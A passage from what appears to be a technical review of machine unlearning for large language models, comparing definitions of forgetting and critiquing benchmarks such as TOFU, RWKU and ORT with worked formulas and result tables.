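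The main drawback is that the developer has to train a large model from scratch, which approximate unlearning was supposed to avoid, and must also run the old model on all the prompts. Using fewer prompts takes less computation, but the new model may lack abilities that they don't cover. The developer also can't simply reuse the original training texts as prompts. If a prompt states that Wattenbach was born in 1819, the new model may learn the year from the prompt, and the inequality no longer applies. Somebody would have to find such texts first, just as for retraining.

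### Making a familiar name look unfamiliar

Other researchers have tried to define forgetting by what happens inside the model while it processes a name. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, say that a model has forgotten an entity when its activations for that entity are indistinguishable from those for an unknown one. Let a(x; θ) be the activations that a model with parameters θ computes for a text x, and let x′ be the same text with an unknown name in place of the entity's. The condition is that, for every x,

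distance between a(x; unlearned θ) and a(x′; original θ) ≈ 0.

For example, the unlearned model should process "Who is Harry Potter?" much as the original model processes "Who is Jaime Vasquez?", a question about an invented person. Liu and colleagues similarly substituted other names for Wattenbach's, but they compared next-token probabilities, whereas this definition compares activations.

To change the activations, Yamashita and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites them as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They look for features that respond differently to known and unknown names:

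score = share of known names that activate the feature − share of unknown names that activate it.

A feature that responds to 80% of known names and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. Those above 0.4 count as "known" features, and those below −0.4 as "unknown" features. Training then minimises the following loss at the last token of the entity's name, where z is a feature's value before the autoencoder's activation function:

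loss = Σ max(z + c, 0) over known features + Σ max(c − z, 0) over unknown features.

With c = 1, as in the experiments, a known feature adds nothing to the loss once its value is −1 or lower, and an unknown feature once its value is 1 or higher, so training has a natural end point.

The researchers tested this on 100 people from RWKU, a benchmark about real people. Llama-3.1-8B's score on probes about them fell from 81.1% to 46.8%, while its score on other knowledge barely changed, from 83.9% to 83.5%. The best competing method, a version of RMU, lowered the first score to 56.9%. On Gemma-2-9B, the new method lowered the score from 80.1% to 57.1%. The new method made better trade-offs than the alternatives, but Llama still answered nearly half the probes correctly, so it still has knowledge of these people.

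In another experiment, Yamashita and colleagues trained models further, until the models gave no correct answers about a person or reached the training limit. They then identified the 50 tokens most closely associated with the activation at the end of the person's name and measured what share related to that person. Gradient ascent suppressed the correct answers but left this share almost unchanged. Their own method reduced it substantially, especially in the middle and later layers.

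This is evidence that a model can stop giving the answers while its activations still indicate them. However, these models had undergone more unlearning than the ones that kept their other knowledge intact, so no single model may have achieved both results. The training also targets only the entity's name. A question about "the historian from Rantzau" never activates the name, so the model might process it as before.

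Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that an unknown name is only a stand-in for the state of a retrained model. In addition, if the model treats "Wattenbach" as an unfamiliar name, the name may no longer lead to the facts about him, but his birthplace may still be in the parameters. Defining unlearning as making a name look unfamiliar therefore tests only recognition, which is a weaker requirement than removing everything the model learned about the person.

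### Measuring what remains of an entity

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, look for a pattern that belongs to one person. They run the model on prompts about that person and on other prompts, mostly about different people, and put the activations on a common scale. The person's *signature* is the difference between the averages:

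d = mean(activations for the person) − mean(activations for the other prompts).

Suppose there are only two activations, and their averages are (3, 1) for Wattenbach and (1, 1) for everyone else. The difference, (2, 0), is his signature, so only the first activation distinguishes him. The method, ERUF, reduces the part of an activation that lies along the signature whenever that part is unusually large, and leaves the rest unchanged. It then trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to reproduce the effect without this intervention.

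To judge the result, Mahmood and colleagues combine two measures. One is the share of answers that mention the person's name. The other, EL10, adds up the probability of words associated with the person over the first ten steps of an answer:

EL10 = probability of these words after unlearning / their probability before.

They call a result unstable if more than 5% of answers name the person. Otherwise, they call it attenuation if EL10 is below 1 and obfuscation if EL10 is above 1.

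| Model and method | Answers naming the person | EL10 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ERUF | 1.1% | 0.052 | Attenuation |
| Llama 3B, ERUF | 0% | 3.06 | Obfuscation |
| Qwen 8B, ERUF | 3.3% | 11.03 | Obfuscation |
| Qwen 14B, ERUF | 0.5% | 0.035 | Attenuation |
| Llama 8B, ReGLU | 1.5% | 13.13 | Obfuscation |
| Llama 8B, SimNPO | 72.7% | 0.82 | Unstable |

ReGLU and SimNPO are competing methods. Llama 3B would have had the best result in the table if a tester had counted only names, but words associated with the forgotten people had become three times as probable as before.

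EL10 measures the model's output probabilities. It can reveal information that a single answer hides, but it doesn't measure the model's internal activations. ERUF's training also includes penalties that directly lower the probability of the person's name and of correct answers. Removing either penalty raised EL10 above 1. A low EL10 therefore partly shows that the training lowered the probabilities it targeted.

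Harder questions are a better check of whether the knowledge has been removed. On Llama-3.1-8B, attempts to recover information about the forgotten people through indirect or reworded questions succeeded 63.89% of the time before unlearning and 20.15% afterwards. When the questions left out the person's name, three measures of leakage fell by 73% to 77%, so the method had weakened more than the model's response to the name. But about a third of attempts still succeeded when the questions were in other languages or the prompts pressed the model to answer. The method also suppressed some knowledge of related musicians who were not among the people to be forgotten.

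Mahmood and colleagues found that activations for prompts about the forgotten people moved 5.9 times as far as those for unrelated prompts. The change was targeted, but an activation can move a long way and still carry the same information. The researchers accept that their measures are proxies and don't prove that the information is irrecoverable. Anyone who can remove the adapter also gets the original model back, as with the add-on modules of Prenkaj and colleagues.

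### What a probe can miss or invent

To inspect the activations more directly, a researcher can train a small classifier, called a linear probe, to predict a fact from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the fact, but if it fails, the parameters may still hold information that didn't appear in the activations it examined. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, where probes on the unlearned models don't reach high accuracy but other tests can get the information out.

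Training against a probe makes the probe's results less reliable. If a developer adjusts a model until certain autoencoder features look like those for an unknown name, the information may be gone, or it may have moved to a part of the activations that those features don't represent. The autoencoder also learned its features from the original model, so they may describe the altered model less accurately.

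A probe can also find information that isn't evidence of what the model remembers. Suppose it predicts from the activations at Wattenbach's name that he was German. The name looks German, so a probe might do equally well on a model that had never read about him. Even if the information did come from reading about him, the model might not use it when it answers. It is similarly unclear whether models use the spare routes to facts that Hochman and colleagues found in deeper layers.

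To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's answers change, as Yona and colleagues did with the neuron for Obama. Unused information still counts under the strict definition. A fact the model never uses may be harmless today, but someone with the model's files might find a way to read it.

### A model that never saw the data

A tester needs to know what the same test would produce from a model that never saw the data before treating a successful recovery as proof of memory. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly a test can mislead without this control. The paper examines a type of test in which the tester already has a text and searches for an addition to the prompt that makes the model produce it. If a small addition is enough, the tester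 might conclude that the model still remembers the text.

On TOFU, a Llama 2 model trained on the invented authors needed an average of 2.95 units of added input. After unlearning with seven methods, the averages were between 3.06 and 3.40. This small increase doesn't show that the methods failed, because a model that had never trained on the authors needed 3.07, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between any two of the models. The test could also make a model produce more than 400 random characters, which it could hardly have memorised. The search was in effect training the added input to produce the text, so the information came from the tester.

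This means the test can't show whether the seven methods worked. Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment is more informative because its control scored at most 31.2%, so a much higher score after unlearning would be hard to explain without remaining knowledge. A retrained model can also serve as a control, but its score won't always be zero. *TRACE* (2026) reconstructed far more of the removed text after approximate unlearning than after exact retraining, but still recovered a small fraction after retraining.

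Nobody has a large model trained on everything except the texts about Wattenbach. A tester could at least invent a historian with a German name, choose a random birthplace for him, and run the same test on the original model. If the test produces the invented birthplace as often as it produces "Rantzau" for Wattenbach, it gives no evidence that the model retains information about either man.

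## Do benchmark scores measure any of these definitions?

An unlearning benchmark scores a model's answers to a set of questions. Writing the scoring rule means deciding what a model should answer once it has forgotten, which amounts to choosing a definition. Thaker, Hu and colleagues looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. In 82% of them, the researchers tested the model on separate sets of questions about what it should forget and what it should keep. TOFU and the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP alone appeared in 31%.

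### Two hundred invented authors

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, wanted to imitate the case of a private person whom a single Wikipedia article mentions. To control what the model had read, they had GPT-4 invent 200 authors. In a trial run, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and wrote books with "echoes" or "whispers" in the title, so the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance. The test then works as follows:

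1. GPT-4 writes 20 question-answer pairs about each author, 4,000 in all.
2. The researchers fine-tune a model on all the pairs. For Llama-2-7B, this raised the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98.
3. They choose 2, 10 or 20 authors to forget, which gives a forget set of 40, 200 or 400 pairs.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the base model on the remaining pairs. This is the retrained model.
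5. They apply an unlearning method to the first model and compare it with the second on questions about the forgotten authors.

The fourth step takes little compute because it repeats only the fine-tuning. Both models share their pretraining, so the comparison covers only facts that a model learned in fine-tuning.

The comparison uses one number per question, the *truth ratio*. One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. GPT-4 rewords the correct answer and also writes five false ones on the same pattern, such as that her main genre is romance. Then

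truth ratio = average of P(false answer | question)^(1/length) / P(reworded true answer | question)^(1/length),

with length counted in tokens. The exponent makes long and short answers comparable. If an answer has ten tokens with a probability of 50% each, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.1%, but its adjusted probability is 50%. Maini and colleagues reword the true answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

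Suppose the adjusted probability is 0.8 for the true answer and averages 0.4 for the false ones. The truth ratio is 0.5, and a ratio below 1 means the true answer has a higher adjusted probability than the false ones do on average. If unlearning changes these figures to 0.4 and 0.44, the ratio rises to 1.1. The aim is to match the retrained model, so a higher ratio isn't always better.

Researchers calculate the truth ratio in different ways. *Replay What Matters* (2026) gives a formula with the geometric mean of the false answers' probabilities, while Maini and colleagues use the ordinary average. For two false answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3, so the same model can get quite different truth ratios.

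### A p-value for forgetting

Estimating ε would take hundreds of models, which Maini and colleagues considered infeasible for large language models. They take one unlearned and one retrained model instead, and compare how their truth ratios are distributed over the questions. Let F_U(t) be the share of questions on which the unlearned model's truth ratio is at most t, and F_R(t) the same share for the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two:

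D = max |F_U(t) − F_R(t)|, over all values of t.

If 50% of the unlearned model's ratios are at most 0.8, compared with 30% of the retrained model's, D is at least 0.20. The test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large between two samples from the same distribution. This p-value is TOFU's *forget quality*, and *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) still defines it this way. With n questions for each model, the formulas that Maini and colleagues give reduce to

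significant at the 5% level if D > 1.358 · √(2/n)

p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²).

The result therefore depends heavily on the size of the forget set. Maini and colleagues measured the p-values in the last two columns of this table with Llama-2-7B, and the rest follows from the formulas.

| Questions | Smallest significant gap | p-value for a gap of 0.20 | Original model, before unlearning | Base model, never trained on any TOFU author |
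|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.0005 | 0.165 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.0007 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.030 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.0000002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.003 |

A model with a gap of 0.20 passes easily when it has to forget two authors but fails badly when it has to forget ten. The original model shows the same effect. Its p-values imply a gap of about 0.45 with 40 questions and 0.33 with 400, so by that measure it is closer to the retrained model on the larger set. However, its p-value on that set is 15 orders of magnitude lower.

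The base model never learned about any of the authors, so it has nothing to forget. It still fails the test on the forget sets of 200 and 400 questions, presumably because the retrained model has learned what such biographies look like from the data on the other authors. Maini and colleagues describe the base and retrained models as indistinguishable on the forget set, but at the 5% level that is true only for the smallest forget set.

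A high p-value means that the test found no difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. With 40 questions, an unlearned model could pass while favouring the truth on 12 more questions than the retrained model does. Ranking two passing methods by their p-values would also be a mistake, because if two models had the same distribution and the samples were independent, a p-value of 0.3 would be about as likely as one of 0.9. To show that the models are close, a tester would have to name a gap small enough to ignore and ask enough questions to rule out anything larger. Just for an observed gap of 0.05 to be significant, the test needs nearly 1,500 questions, or about 74 authors.

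The test also does not compare the models' truth ratios question by question. Suppose the retrained model has a truth ratio of 0.5 on one question and 1.5 on another, and the unlearned model has 1.5 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The two distributions are identical, so D is zero, even though the models' ratios differ on both questions.

### Passing by breaking the model

When asked about the plans of an invented author called Raven Marais, one unlearned Llama model replied, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..." Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may assign similarly low probabilities to true and false answers, which would make its truth ratios resemble the retrained model's. It would then have a high forget quality while being far from satisfying (ε, δ)-unlearning. They say this could happen even with random parameters,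 though the random model in their checks failed with all three forget sets.

TOFU therefore reports a second score, model utility. This is the harmonic mean of nine results, from three measures on each of three sets of questions, which cover the other invented authors, real authors and general facts. A single bad result lowers a harmonic mean sharply. Eight results of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.48. In 2024, Maini and colleagues tried four methods on Llama, and none got a forget quality above 0.01 when the model had to forget two authors. When it had to forget more, some methods scored well, but only by making the model unusable.

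A rise in forget quality can also mislead when the model remains fluent. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 8B forget two TOFU authors. They report forget quality as a logarithm, so the best possible score is 0. The model's score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet it still answered, word for word, that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When the researchers scored the original answers instead of the reworded ones, forget quality dropped to −31.05. A score of −5.03 still clearly fails at the 5% level, but a reader could easily mistake the improvement for partial forgetting.

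Their alternative, FADE, needs no fixed answers. It samples 100 answers to each question from each model and checks how probable the other model finds them:

FADE = average of ln(p_retrained / p_unlearned) over the retrained model's answers + average of ln(p_unlearned / p_retrained) over the unlearned model's answers.

A FADE of zero means that the two models answer alike. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the retrained model gives each a 50% probability. If the original model gives the true answer a 90% probability, its FADE is 0.88. If unlearning cuts that probability to 1%, FADE rises to 2.25 because the model now suppresses the true answer too strongly. Cho and colleagues found this pattern on TOFU, where many methods left the model further from the retrained one than it had been before unlearning.

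FADE measures closeness to a retrained model better than forget quality does, at least when comparing the models' answers. Its score still depends on which questions the tester asks, and computing it requires a retrained model.

### Two hundred famous people

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, work with real people, so they have no retrained model. They took a list of famous people and kept the 200 with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages. A developer receives a name, such as Stephen King, and the original model, but no forget set and no retain set. The benchmark has 13,131 probes about the people to be forgotten:

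- 3,268 sentences from Wikipedia with a blank to fill in
- 2,879 direct questions
- 6,984 questions altered to draw the answer out. Some ask the model to play a role or to answer in another language, and others describe the person and ask for the name.

Jin and colleagues kept only the questions that Llama 3 8B could answer. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring facts. For example, after unlearning Stephen King, a model should fail to answer who wrote *The Shining* but should still answer correctly who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

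The score for each answer is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. If the correct answer is "Stephen King", then "It was not Stephen King" scores 100%, and "the man who wrote *Carrie*" scores zero. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) treats these scores as a quick way to tune a method and compare it with older work, but relies mainly on judges' ratings of the answers.

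Lower is always better on these probes, so RWKU measures how few of the listed facts a model gives, not how close it is to a model that never read about King, which would guess some answers correctly. The best overall result on Llama 3 8B came from a prompt telling the model to act as if it had forgotten the person. This lowered the score for facts about the person from 79.6 to 12.8 without changing the parameters, but it also lowered the score for neighbouring facts from 90.7 to 55.7. On the smaller Phi-3, the score for facts about the person fell only from 51.8 to 36.0.

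RWKU also tests for traces of the training texts by comparing the model's loss on passages about the person with its loss on unrelated passages. The test assumes that a model has lower loss on passages it was trained on. Gradient ascent on Wikipedia passages raised the loss on passages about the person from 226.7 to 1,640.9, but it also raised the loss on unrelated passages from 230.4 to 766.2, which suggests general damage to the model.

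How harmless a method looks also depends on which neighbouring facts a benchmark tests. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2026) distinguish direct neighbours, which are things linked to a person, from indirect neighbours, who are merely similar people. For Benedetto Varchi, Florence is a direct neighbour, and other Italian historians of about the same period are indirect ones. RWKU and the Wikipedia benchmark that includes Wattenbach test direct neighbours, whereas TOFU tests indirect ones, so a method that damages what the model knows about Florence could look harmless on TOFU. Bushipaka and colleagues also object that RWKU's targets are too famous, since realistic requests would come from people with a moderate online presence.

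### Small changes to ordinary questions

Thaker and colleagues combined two TOFU questions into one prompt, one about an author to be forgotten, Nikolai Abilov, and one about an author to be kept, Adwoa Ampomah. The retrained model gave a wrong answer about Abilov and named Ampomah correctly. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors replied to the whole prompt with "I'm not sure I can help with that." Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, but the classifier did not flag this prompt, and the model named both authors correctly.

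Both methods did well on retained facts when each question was asked alone, but much worse when questions were asked in pairs. Gradient ascent was hardly affected, although its answers about retained authors were worse to begin with. The other two methods seem to have learned to sort prompts into forbidden and permitted ones, which works only if every prompt clearly belongs to one group.

A name filter is the extreme case of the same approach. Thaker and colleagues wrote one that checks both the question and the answer for a forgotten author's full name. On TOFU it blocked between 99.7% and 100% of the questions about forgotten authors and none of the others. It missed only one question-answer pair, which used just the author's surname. The filter gives every answer containing the name a probability of zero, which makes the truth ratio undefined. It therefore succeeds only on scores based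 on the text of the answers.

Thaker and colleagues found a related weakness on WMDP, which targets a subject rather than a person. They took questions on subjects the model should have kept and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term associated with the forgotten subject. The original model generally did slightly better after this change, but the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU dropped by 28%.

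Changing the form of a question can reveal more. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, asked about the same facts in several ways and measured how far unlearning had reduced the probability of the correct answer:

| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | 58% | 34% | 5% |
| Gradient ascent | – | 49% | 20% |

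Refusal training uses questions and answers, and its effect weakens as the test departs from that format. Jin and colleagues had seen the same pattern on RWKU, where a model trained to refuse scored 13.4 on direct questions and 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences.

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of tokens such as "1947", King's year of birth, but a multiple-choice answer may be just the letter "A", which the training never made less likely. The columns aren't fully comparable, because a model with no knowledge of the answer would still give the right letter some probability. With four options, that would be about 25%, a reduction of about 72% from an original probability of 90%. Reductions of 5% and 20% are still far smaller.

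Ye and colleagues built a benchmark called ORT from such variations and developed a method that does better on it. The method changes the parameters so that the model treats one person as another, for example Stephen King as Donald Trump. The forgetting then carries over to other forms of question, but the model may attribute facts about Trump's life to King. A model that had never read about King would have no basis for making that association.

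### The tests side by side

| Test | Reference model | Evidence | Definition it comes closest to | Main way to pass without forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forget quality | Fine-tuned without the forget set | Truth ratios on 40 to 400 questions | Closeness to a retrained model | Use a small forget set, or damage the model |
| TOFU, answer scores | None | Overlap with the true answers and their probability | Silence | Filter out the name |
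| FADE | Fine-tuned without the forget set | Probabilities of sampled answers | Closeness to a retrained model, in answers | Imitate it only on the questions tested |
| RWKU, probes | None | Overlap with the true answers | Silence | Tell the model to act ignorant |
| RWKU, test on passages | None | Loss on passages about the person | Removal of the texts' influence | Raise the loss on those passages |
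| ORT | None | Probability of the true answer in four forms | Silence, however the question is worded | Mistake the person for someone else |
| Wikipedia Person Unlearning | None | Ratings of answers on five criteria | Imitating a model that never read about the person | Learn to apologise |
| Retraining on other facts | Original model after the same retraining | Recovery of facts left out of the retraining | Absence from the parameters | Hide each fact separately |

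None of these tests scores a model on uncertainty alone. A truth ratio near 1 can indicate uncertainty, but TOFU scores it highly only when the retrained model is equally uncertain.

### What recent scores support

*Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) has some of the strongest published results for unlearning whole people. Its method, CAE, collects facts about a person from the database Wikidata and edits the model so that the changes for different facts point in a similar direction. Across 100 people from RWKU, unlearned one at a time, CAE cut Llama 3 8B's score on the targeted people from 79.6 to 15.9, while its score on neighbouring facts fell from 90.7 to 72.2. NPO left the score on neighbouring facts at almost the same level, 72.6, but lowered the score on the targeted people only to 26.2.

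These figures support the claim that the edited model reveals far fewer of the listed facts in response to RWKU's probes. It scored lower than the original model on all three kinds (18.2 on blanks, 7.4 on direct questions and 22.0 on altered questions), so CAE's effect depends less on the form of the probe than that of refusal training. CAE worked less well when a question didn't name the person. The scores don't show whether the facts have left the parameters, or whether the model resembles one that never read about these people. Instructing a model to act ignorant gives a lower forgetting score, 12.8, without removing any facts from its parameters.

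On TOFU, the same study made a model forget 20 authors, again one at a time. CAE had the second-best combined score for forgetting and retained ability, at 72.41%. The researchers measured forgetting by the overlap with the correct answers and the probability of those answers, and did not use forget quality. Gradient ascent reduced that probability from 0.99 to 0.0009. Without the retrained model's figure, nobody can tell whether this is excellent forgetting or far too low. A good result "on TOFU" may therefore involve no comparison with retraining.

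Scores on RWKU are also hard to compare between papers. Yamashita and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it contains the whole true answer, with no partial credit. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) unlearns the first ten people on the list one at a time and averages their scores. *RepSelect* (2026) unlearns ten people together and reports how much of the forgetting remains after an attacker retrains the model on half of the passages.

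Even the choice of people affects the scores. In a repeat of the CAE test on Llama 3 8B with only ten people, the forgetting score was slightly better, at 12.9, but the score on neighbouring facts fell by 34 points, from 87.6 to 53.5. Over the full hundred people, it fell by 18 or 19 points.
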